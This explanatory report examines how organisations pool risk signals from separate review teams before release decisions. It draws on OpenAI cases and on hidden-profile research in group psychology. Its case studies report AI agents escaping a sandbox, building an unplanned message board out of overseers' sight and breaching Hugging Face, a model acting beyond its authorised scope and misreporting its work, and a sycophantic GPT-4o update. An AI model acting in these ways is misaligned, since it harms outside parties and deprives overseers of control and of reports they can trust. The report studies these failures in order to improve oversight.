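# How organisations pool risk signals from separate review teams before a release decision

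## What is a risk signal, and who holds the signals before a release?

Before an organisation releases a product that could hurt people, it usually asks several teams to examine it. A drug company has toxicologists and physicians, a space agency has engineers for each part of the vehicle, and a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) has people who measure what a model can do and others who try to make it fail. Each team learns part of what could go wrong. Somebody else then decides whether to release the product, usually without having seen the teams' evidence first-hand.

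Accident researchers have studied this gap for half a century. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) examines the public inquiries into three major disasters. Turner's list of their shared causes includes rigid beliefs inside institutions, decoy problems that distracted attention, and the neglect of complaints from outside. An organisation that neglects a complaint fails to use a warning it already has.

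### The terms

A restaurant that wants to add mussels to its menu supplies an example of each term.

| Term | Meaning | In the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Risk signal | Any observation, from a test score to a tester's unease, that makes a serious fault more or less likely | A cook thinks one crate smells slightly wrong |
| Review team | A group that examines one aspect of a case and reports on it | Two kitchen hands check the fridges |
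| Release decision | The choice to release a product, hold it back, restrict it or withdraw it | Whether mussels go on tonight's menu |
| Pooling | Bringing findings from several teams together and judging them as one body of evidence | Cook, kitchen hands and buyer compare notes: odd smell, warm fridge, new supplier |
| Case owner | The named person or body that must follow one case across all teams until somebody decides or closes it | The sous-chef chases every question about the mussels until they reach the table or the bin |
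| Decision right | The authority to release, stop or resume, as distinct from the duty to advise | Only the head chef can strike the dish |
| Escalation | Passing a finding to someone with more authority, under a stated rule or by judgement | Kitchen hands must tell the head chef about any fridge above 5 °C |

The smell, the fridge or the supplier alone would probably not be enough reason to hold back the dish, but all three together might be, which is why it helps to pool signals.

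A clean test result is a risk signal too, because it is evidence against a fault, though how strong that evidence is depends on whether the test could have caught the fault. A risk signal differs from a risk source, which international standards define as any element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. For example, the smell of burning is a signal of bad wiring, which is the risk source. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of unresolved questions in the field, gives ambiguous decision authority as an example of an organisational risk source.

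The people who advise on a release often have no power to stop it, even when they are right about a fault. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's top management can approve or reject its recommendations.

Organisations escalate some risk signals by rule and leave others to individual judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule for alerts about models that act on computers during training. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A tester who only finds a model odd has no such threshold and has to judge whether the oddness is worth a senior person's time.

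### Who examines a frontier AI model

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. People in six roles commonly examine one before release. These roles don't necessarily match departments, because companies divide the work differently.

Capability evaluators set the model tasks and score the results. Some tasks measure usefulness, such as mathematics or coding, and others test whether the model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The scores are easy to present at a meeting, but as Ziosi and colleagues point out, they measure what a model can do, which is only part of what makes it dangerous. The tests may also understate ability, because evaluators may give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. Small changes in the wording of a task can also change the score.

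Misuse and security testers attack the model as an adversary would, a practice known as red teaming. They report specific break-ins, such as a wording that gets the model to give forbidden instructions or a way out of a closed network. They cannot report attacks they did not think of, and Ziosi and colleagues judge that red teaming depends heavily on skill and regularly misses failures before deployment. What testers find also depends on what they are asked to test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the company's checks at that time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but it used its tests for deception and made-up facts more to track progress than to stop a release.

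Alignment researchers ask whether a model does what its developers intend, including when it could get away with doing something else. They read training records, behaviour flagged by automated monitors and, where the model writes it out, its reasoning. Their view depends on what the model writes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that monitors can catch a cheating model more easily if it states its intention to cheat in its reasoning than if it leaves that out. These researchers also see the model mostly in settings the developer built, before customers use it for their own purposes.

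Product teams run the user trials. In an A/B test, they give a new version to a small share of users and compare it with the old one. OpenAI says these tests provide thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. A product team therefore knows what people like, but is badly placed to detect a harm that people enjoy. Experienced model designers also talk to each new version, which OpenAI staff call "vibe checks". A designer may notice something that no test covers, but reports it as an impression, without a number or a known cause.

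According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers check the developer's claims, look for its blind spots, and make a model's capabilities and risks more transparent. Their access varies a great deal. Over several months before it launched GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red teamers snapshots of the model at different stages of training and safety work, according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A fault found in an early snapshot may not be in the final model, and only someone who has both the finding and the final model can check.

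In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from four organisations would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on what each assessment needs, they get access to saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, and can talk with researchers. The work is divided among the four organisations, so someone still has to combine their findings. Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers, Goodfire analyses models during training, METR looks at alignment and monitoring in the largest training run, and Transluce searches for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

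Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. This matters for pooling because a half-formed worry is likely to appear first in casual messages between colleagues. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Assessors may also find it hard to pass on what they hear. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which Apollo cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests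 to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

Legal and policy staff know which duties apply to each model and what the company has promised regulators. They seldom run tests, so they depend on the other teams' written records. The law also influences which risks they look for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers duties under Californian and EU law, applies to models the company has deployed externally. In some cases it also covers models used internally, but only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. A lawyer who relied only on that document would have little reason to ask about other risks from a model that only employees use.

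Suppose an evaluator knows that a model is good at finding software flaws, a security engineer knows that one test network has an old flaw, and an alignment researcher has twice seen the model take a forbidden shortcut. Each could reasonably consider their own finding minor, but someone who knew all three would not run that model on that network.

### Three points at which somebody decides

The release of a frontier model involves three stages, and somebody can say no at each one. OpenAI distinguishes research, in which staff train and test the model in a sandbox (a computing environment that restricts what the model can reach); internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, in which people and organisations outside the company use it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

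Whether to continue training a model was once mainly a technical and financial decision. It now carries risks for outsiders. In July 2026, models under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, gave the incident as one reason to strengthen the company's safeguards across all stages of training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by late September, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from rewards. On this view, developers face the decision repeatedly for as long as training lasts.

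The next stage is use inside the company, which outsiders know least about. OpenAI employees can connect a model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Employees often get the most advanced systems first, yet Ziosi and colleagues find that far less is known about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release. They cite researchers who suspect that developers may largely lack internal rules for these decisions. For AI, then, a release decision has to include the decision to let staff use a model.

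Public release is the stage most people have in mind, but it has no exact starting point, because an A/B test already puts the model in front of real users. Risk signals also continue after release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies provide for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it.

The importance of a finding can change between stages. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls once a model has wider access. A researcher might note during training that a model sometimes searches for passwords, which may be tolerable in a sealed sandbox. If an employee connects the same model to the company's code months later, that note becomes important, and whoever approves the connection needs to have read it.

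### Seven steps from observation to action

A signal has to survive seven steps before it does any good, and it can be lost at each.

1. Somebody notices it. This fails when people are so sure a fault cannot occur that they explain the evidence away, the sort of rigid belief that Turner found in the disaster inquiries.
2. Somebody records it. A tester with a vague unease and a form that asks only for scores will probably write nothing.
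3. Somebody passes it on. This fails when the person who holds the finding assumes that another team has already reported it.
4. Somebody combines it with other findings. This fails when each team compares its own result with its own threshold and every result passes. Developers' safety frameworks tend to invite this, since Ziosi and colleagues find that they mostly judge risks one at a time and often leave out, or leave implicit, how to judge the total.
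5. Somebody weighs it. A precise number can win over a tester's impression merely because it is precise, even where the number measures something else.
6. Somebody decides. This fails when nobody is sure who has the authority to stop the release, so that it goes ahead by default.
7. Somebody follows up. A release may go out on condition that a team fixes a fault within a month, and the condition lapses because no one person had to check.

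In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a process that lets any employee flag a suspected incident to its safety and alignment teams, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, which draws on reporting by Axios. Reviewers then sort each case into one of three tracks. The company publishes cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, while larger investigations can take longer. The process gives employees a way to record a concern and pass it on, but its deadlines apply to public disclosure and do not require anyone to fix the fault or raise it at the next release decision.

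An organisation can be fairly good at each of the seven steps and still lose a large share of its warnings. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, a signal would get through all seven with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. The figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is unrealistic. A team that records signals carefully probably also passes them on, which would raise the chance of a signal getting through.

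### Missing information and unused information

After an accident, people say that the organisation "did not know", which can describe two different failures. In one, nobody had the information: no test covered the fault, no tester came across it, and no user complained. In the other, somebody had the information before the decision, but the decision-maker did not use it. This second failure includes cases where several people each held only part of the warning, and the parts would have pointed to the fault if anyone had put them together.

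If information is missing, the organisation needs new tests, deeper access or more time. Pooling cannot help because no team has the information. Unused information requires changes at the later steps, such as a better route to the decision, a case owner, or a clearer decision right. Running more tests to fix this second failure may produce more findings that go unused.

It can be hard to tell whether a risk signal was missing or was present but not acted on, and one case can involve both. When OpenAI released an overly flattering update of GPT-4o in April 2025, no deployment test measured flattery, but some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. Hindsight makes the distinction harder to draw. After a fault comes to light, investigators can nearly always find somebody who had a doubt, but they rarely count the doubts people raised about products that turned out to be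 sound. A fair inquiry has to establish what a person had observed before the decision, whom they told, and whether the observation, together with the other evidence available then, would have justified holding the product back.

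## What happened when AI developers had warnings held by separate teams?

OpenAI has published enough about three of its decisions to show, at least in part, who held which warning and when. In April 2025 it released a model that some of its testers had doubts about. In June and July 2026 it let a security test continue, and later restarted it, while different groups of staff each had evidence that the models were escaping their sandbox. In September 2026 it held a model back. Most of the evidence comes from the company's own accounts, which it wrote afterwards and which rarely name the person who decided.

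### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI wrote a week later that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company said this could pose a risk to mental health, and admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

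The fault seems to have come from a combination of changes. Developers train such a model partly by scoring its answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then merges them into one candidate. This candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

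Several groups had a view of the merged model or of the problem it turned out to have.

| Source of evidence | What it showed before launch | Its place in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results, including on behaviour | Counted in favour; none of them tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The reason OpenAI gives for launching |
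| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style; nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy | Considered and overruled |
| Safety evaluations | OpenAI mentions no failure | Could block a launch, but mostly covered malicious users |
| Research on mirroring and emotional reliance | No result for this update | None, because the work was not yet part of the deployment process |
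| Staff discussions of sycophancy in GPT-4o | A known concern "for a while" | None that OpenAI describes |

OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to withhold the update solely because of the testers' impressions, even though the evaluations and user trial had gone well. It launched the update because the trial users had responded well. On 2 May it said that launching had been the wrong decision.

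Besides launching or withholding the update, OpenAI could have waited a few days, asked the testers to describe more precisely what bothered them, and let the researchers who studied emotional reliance try the model. Those researchers would have had a fair chance of recognising what the testers had noticed but not named. OpenAI does not say whether the two groups ever talked about this update.

The user trial also deserved less weight than it got. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings, then judged it partly on the same kind of ratings in the trial. A model that had learnt to please people would do well in such a trial, as would one that had simply improved, so the result was little help in distinguishing them. The evaluations had a similar weakness, since maths and coding scores have little to do with flattery. The testers were fewer and their concerns vaguer, but they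 provided the only evidence in the review that bore on the actual fault.

OpenAI writes "we" throughout its account, so outsiders cannot tell who decided to launch or whether that person had spoken to the testers directly. A tester's unease could not block a launch the way a failed safety evaluation could.

OpenAI began rolling out the model on Thursday 24 April, finished on Friday, and monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night, staff tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

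In its account of 2 May, the company promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and flaws in personality, as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It had not announced the April update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle, but it now promised to announce such updates and list their known limitations.

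OpenAI's promise to block releases on qualitative evidence addresses the failure directly, but it doesn't specify how much unease is enough. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it does not say whether testers had felt uneasy about the others. If they often had, blocking every model that felt odd to someone would hold back many sound ones. If such unease was rare, the company had an unusually strong warning in April.

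### The weeks before the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether to stop a test, and later whether to resume it. Neither decision was about a public release. Two models took part in the breach of Hugging Face, and the one that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the models as agents, able to operate a computer by themselves for many steps, and switched off some of the safeguards in customers' versions to measure the models' full ability. Each agent had its own task, but all of them could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. During training runs in May, agents had begun to leave notes for one another there, and the notes grew into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had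 planned.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The last column lists the people who had the information at the time, according to the report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and sees cases of forbidden internet access | That team, which OpenAI does not name |
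| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and find that agents are using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | The responders and on-call staff |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory breaks down under the agents' traffic. Responders find that an intruder has administrator-level control of it, and take it offline | The incident responders |
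| 5–6 July | Staff revoke credentials, close the weaknesses they know of and rebuild the service | The leaders responsible for detection and response do not grasp that the message board exists or why it matters |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | OpenAI does not name who approved this |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as its account shows |
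| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as its account shows |
| 19 July | A new alert leads responders to ExploitGym, and they begin to stop the runs | The responders, who see no link to Hugging Face yet |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and informs Hugging Face | Both companies |

The responders knew about the message board on 27 June. Their leaders still did not know about it more than a week later, although the leaders' teams were then dealing with a break-in on the service that hosted the board. OpenAI does not say where communication failed. The responders may have recorded the information in a place that nobody checked in July, or different people may have been on call. The company also does not say what the unnamed team did with its observation in May, more than six weeks before the breach.

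Each finding had a fairly harmless explanation. OpenAI trains its models to communicate through an official tool and does not regard communication between agents as a problem in itself, so staff could treat a few stray notes as a curiosity. A compromised service looked like an ordinary security problem, which staff fix by closing the hole. Someone who had both findings could have drawn a more worrying conclusion, that many agents were sharing ways around their restrictions and would probably look for another hole once staff had closed the first. After the restart, the agents took about a day to reach the internet and build a new board. OpenAI later found that the prototype had been trained while the first board and the forbidden internet access were available, so the behaviour was likely to continue after any repair to Artifactory.

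The advice of 27 June is the hardest part to judge. ExploitGym is a test of hacking, so an alert about hacking during it can easily look like a normal part of the test. The on-call staff may have seen it that way, but nobody outside the company can check, because it has not published their reasons. The commentator Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the postmortem contains essentially no reasoning by OpenAI's employees. This is a serious gap for anyone studying why warnings fail to reach a decision. The table gives only dates and actions, so readers cannot tell whether the advice was a careful judgement that turned out badly or a hurried one.

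It is also unclear who had the authority to decide. OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" against stopping, which suggests that someone else could have ordered a stop. The company's later plans include clarifying who may pause or end such activity.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the record that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The dates support at least that much. They do not prove that a fully informed leader would have kept the tests off on 7 July, because that leader would also have known that the service had been rebuilt and that staff had fixed a list of weaknesses.

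Even after the breach, OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to understand its own. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data had been affected. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved while investigating the new alert, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Neither company had connected these facts until they shared their findings.

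Some information was missing altogether because OpenAI had pointed its automated monitors mainly at employees' use of coding agents, and less at training and testing. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by August would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible but generous, since OpenAI expanded this monitoring after seeing what the agents did.

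### The employees who wrote to executives

A *New York Times* investigation, published on 29 September 2026 and carried in full by DT Next, found that two employees had emailed top executives about this weakness months before the breach. They said that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests needed to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company then added no security protocols.

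The newspaper's own evidence shows that executives read the two employees' warning and answered it, although the story opens with the claim that they ignored the employees. Their answer, as reported, was about the schedule and gave no reason to think that the monitoring was good enough. A company may accept a risk for the sake of speed, but someone then has to judge how large the risk is, and nothing in the reported exchange shows that anyone did.

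Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the newspaper that the company was committed to safety, took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He added that it recognised a need to move faster and had slowed some AI development. His reply, as printed, does not address the two emails.

The evidence for the emails is fairly good but incomplete. The reporters saw messages and spoke to staff, who stayed anonymous because they had no permission to talk. The newspaper disclosed in the story that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The story does not make clear whether the employees had ExploitGym in mind or testing in general, and it does not identify the executives who replied. Employees said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, while Sam Altman, the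 chief executive, was not closely involved. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, took the story as proof of greed and called for new management. The emails show that the concern reached people with authority, but one can only guess whether a different answer would have led to better monitoring, and whether that monitoring would have been ready by July.

The emails and the message board are different failures and need different remedies. Responders had the finding about the message board in June, but their leaders still didn't have it in July. A better route between them might have changed the decision to resume. The emails did arrive, and a faster route would only have brought the same answer sooner. The employees needed an executive who had to deal with the substance of their complaint. The GPT-4o testers were in the same position, since the people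 who decided knew of their doubts and set them aside. The alert of 27 June falls between these two kinds of failure. The people responsible for assessing it did so, but apparently nobody more senior looked at their conclusion.

In a smaller episode from the same investigation, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security, found a flaw in September that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations on a compromised device. They reported it through OpenAI's official programme for such flaws, but the report languished. Patrick Wardle, one of the researchers, then contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. He said all of them were responsive, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. Wardle's personal contacts made up for the failure of the official route, but most people who find a flaw don't have friends at the company.

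Other, older complaints about security at OpenAI concern a different danger. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that staff had raised concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Those employees feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal the company's technology. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. These accounts lend some support to the claim that security concerns tended to lose out to speed, but they are not warnings that a model would attack another company.

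On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The complaint alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while it assured the public that it tested them under strict controls, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That wording leaves open whether OpenAI noticed the signs, and a court may eventually have to decide who knew what. Bonta also blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

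OpenAI disputes these allegations. Pusateri said that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major developer has found. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their own models escaped test environments. At a conference covered in Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), Altman called the incident a complete mistake but rejected the state's account of it. He said he learnt the scale of the incident when a member of staff who worked on safety or security wrote to him that they had never seen anything like it in their career. That message did reach him, but only after the agents had done the damage.

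### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September 2026, the day before the newspaper published its story about the emails, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to bring the model to ChatGPT and to Codex, its coding tool, in October. This time the company acted on the problems its staff had found before launch.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that gives two reasons for holding the model back. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, and it fell short in how it told users what work it had done. Jain also said that the model was less prone than its predecessors to "laziness", meaning giving up when a task gets difficult.

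The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, and other outlets relayed further details from its reporting. The model sometimes continued projects without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). Jain's public statement is milder and mentions only how the model communicates. The difference matters because a model that misreports its work carelessly needs a different fix from one that conceals it.

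The Hugging Face incident helps to explain the trade-off Jain described between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to join the board. A model that never gives up will try other methods when the permitted ones fail. The same change in GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have improved its results on laziness and worsened them on scope. If separate teams ran those two measurements, both may have missed the connection.

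Very little is public about how OpenAI weighed these findings. Jain told the *Journal* that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not say which, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out. The September reports do not give the scores or the passing threshold, or say whether OpenAI set that threshold before the tests. They do not say whether missing it on one measure would have been enough to block the release, or whether the improvement on laziness counted in the model's favour. They also do not say who made the final decision, or whether anyone inside the company argued for release.

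When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September, it described the model as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint. Both findings can be true because they come from different tests. But anyone who used GPT-6 Astra as the standard for its successor had to decide how to interpret the disagreement, which OpenAI did not mention in its September statements.

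In May 2025 OpenAI promised to let problems of behaviour block a launch, and in September 2026 they did. This does not prove that OpenAI had learnt from GPT-4o, because the evidence was also easier to act on. The GPT-4o testers had only an impression that something was wrong, and the numbers were good. The people who assessed GPT-6.1 Astra had poor results on named tests, though the public does not know which ones. The decision does not show whether an impression alone would now be enough to block a launch.

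OpenAI was also under unusual pressure, which gave it strong reasons to hold back a doubtful model, whatever its usual procedure for weighing evidence. On 20 September an agent in training had got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, a monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but within days it suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

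OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited two to seven weeks longer for a new version.

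## Why do groups overlook what only one member knows?

In June 2026 OpenAI's responders knew that agents had built a message board, but in July the leaders dealing with the break-in did not. Putting everyone who knows something in one room before a decision may not be enough to prevent this. Psychologists have tested the approach since the 1980s and found that groups often miss the best answer even when their members have, between them, every fact needed to find it.

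### The student election experiment

Researchers usually test this with a hidden profile, a group task in which members can identify the best answer only by combining facts that each of them holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four university students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president.

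The researchers wrote 16 facts about each candidate and used other people's earlier ratings to class each one as good, neutral or bad. Candidate A had eight good facts, four neutral and four bad. B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad, so A was the best candidate by these ratings.

In some groups every member read everything, while in others each member read a selection that made A look poor. In one version, each member saw all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones. No good point about A went to more than one member, so the four members together had all eight. Each member also saw all four of B's good points but only one of B's bad ones. Another version split the facts so that two members would lean towards B and two towards C.

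The students chose a candidate privately. They then gave back the descriptions, wrote down what they remembered and met to reach a joint decision.

| | Everyone read everything | Facts split to favour B | Facts split to favour B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who preferred A before discussion | 67% | 25% | 21% |
| Members who preferred A afterwards | 85% | 20% | 17% |
| Groups that chose A | 83% of 18 | 24% of 21 | 12% of 17 |

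Discussion helped the fully informed groups and slightly hurt the others. Where the facts favoured B, private support for B rose from 61 to 75 percent. This happened even though Stasser and Titus had warned all the students that their colleagues might have information they lacked.

In 52 of the 56 groups that reached a decision, the winner had led, or tied for the lead, in the members' private choices. Seven groups with split facts chose A, but each started with at least two members who already preferred him, so the groups hardly ever discovered A through discussion.

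### Three reviewers and two models

Stasser and Titus also describe a simpler case with three people and two options, which fits a release review well. Suppose a company must choose between two candidate models, Alder and Birch, and all the facts below matter equally.

| | Alder's strengths | Birch's strengths |
|---|---|---|
| All three reviewers know | Follows long instructions | Fast; cheap; good at coding; popular in trials |
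| Only the security tester knows | Resists known attacks; stays inside its sandbox | |
| Only the alignment researcher knows | Admits its mistakes; stops when told | |
| Only the product lead knows | Flatters less; says when it is unsure | |

Each of the three reviewers knows three strengths of Alder and four of Birch, and so prefers Birch. Together they know seven strengths of Alder but only the same four of Birch, so Alder is the better choice. They would vote unanimously for Birch, and averaging their scores would lead to the same mistake.

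The security tester could change the result by mentioning both of her private findings. Each of her colleagues would then know five strengths of Alder and switch to it. She would still prefer Birch until somebody else spoke up, because she would have learnt nothing new.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of group decisions, summarises the meta-analysis as finding that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information. "Eight times" could refer to probabilities or to odds. The effect is large either way, but the two measures differ a good deal here. In the 1985 experiment, fully informed groups were between four and five times as likely to choose A, but their odds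 of doing so were about 22 times as high.

### Why the shared facts win

A fact known to three people has three chances of coming up. If each reviewer independently has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, chance of coming up, while a fact known to only one has a 30 percent chance. On average, the group hears 2.6 of Birch's four strengths and 2.5 of Alder's seven, so Birch sounds slightly better even though nobody has argued unfairly.

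This explanation is incomplete. Everyone already knew Birch's strengths, so hearing them again should change nobody's mind. Each reviewer would also hear, on average, 1.2 of their colleagues' four private findings, all of which favour Alder. A reviewer who included each fact only once would then count an average of 4.2 strengths for Alder and four for Birch. Discussion should therefore move people slightly towards the better option, but the students in 1985 moved slightly away from it.

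Stasser and Titus think one reason is that people more easily recall facts that suit their current preference, and feel expected to argue for it. After discussion, students in the groups with split facts recalled more good points about the winning candidate than before, although most had already read those points. They did not show a similar gain in recalling his bad points, which other group members could have told them.

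Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that discussing shared facts did little to make groups' decisions more accurate. Groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. All three members received the same half of the information, and the researchers divided the other half evenly among them. The groups talked more about the shared half, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

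Even a complete exchange of information may not help if people have already picked a favourite. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested this without live discussion in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*. Participants studied their own part of a personnel case, then read a record of a discussion in which the members had exchanged everything. They still hardly ever found the best candidate. They seem to have judged the new facts by how well these fitted their first choice. A later comparison with groups that actually met gave a lower estimate, that almost half would fail for this reason even if they exchanged every relevant fact.

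Shared facts may also seem more credible because other people can confirm them. When the product lead says Birch is cheap, two colleagues can agree, but nobody else can vouch for what only the security tester saw. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the failure to people not discounting repetition as they should. Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek reported in 2003 that people were more likely to switch from the worse option to the better one when shared information was not repeated. This fits the idea that confirmation adds credibility, but repetition also makes a fact easier to remember, so the evidence for this cause is weaker than for the other two.

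### What helps a group find the hidden answer

Members can ask better questions if they know who is supposed to know what. Stewart and Stasser tested this in 1995 by assigning expert roles that the whole group knew about. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a summary for general readers that draws on a 2004 review, lists awareness of one another's knowledge among the factors that help groups bring out unshared facts. The students in the 1985 study had only a general warning that their information might differ. With known roles, colleagues can notice that the security expert has not spoken yet, and may also believe her even if no one else can confirm what she says. The same summary recommends telling people to recall relevant information before the meeting, which takes little effort.

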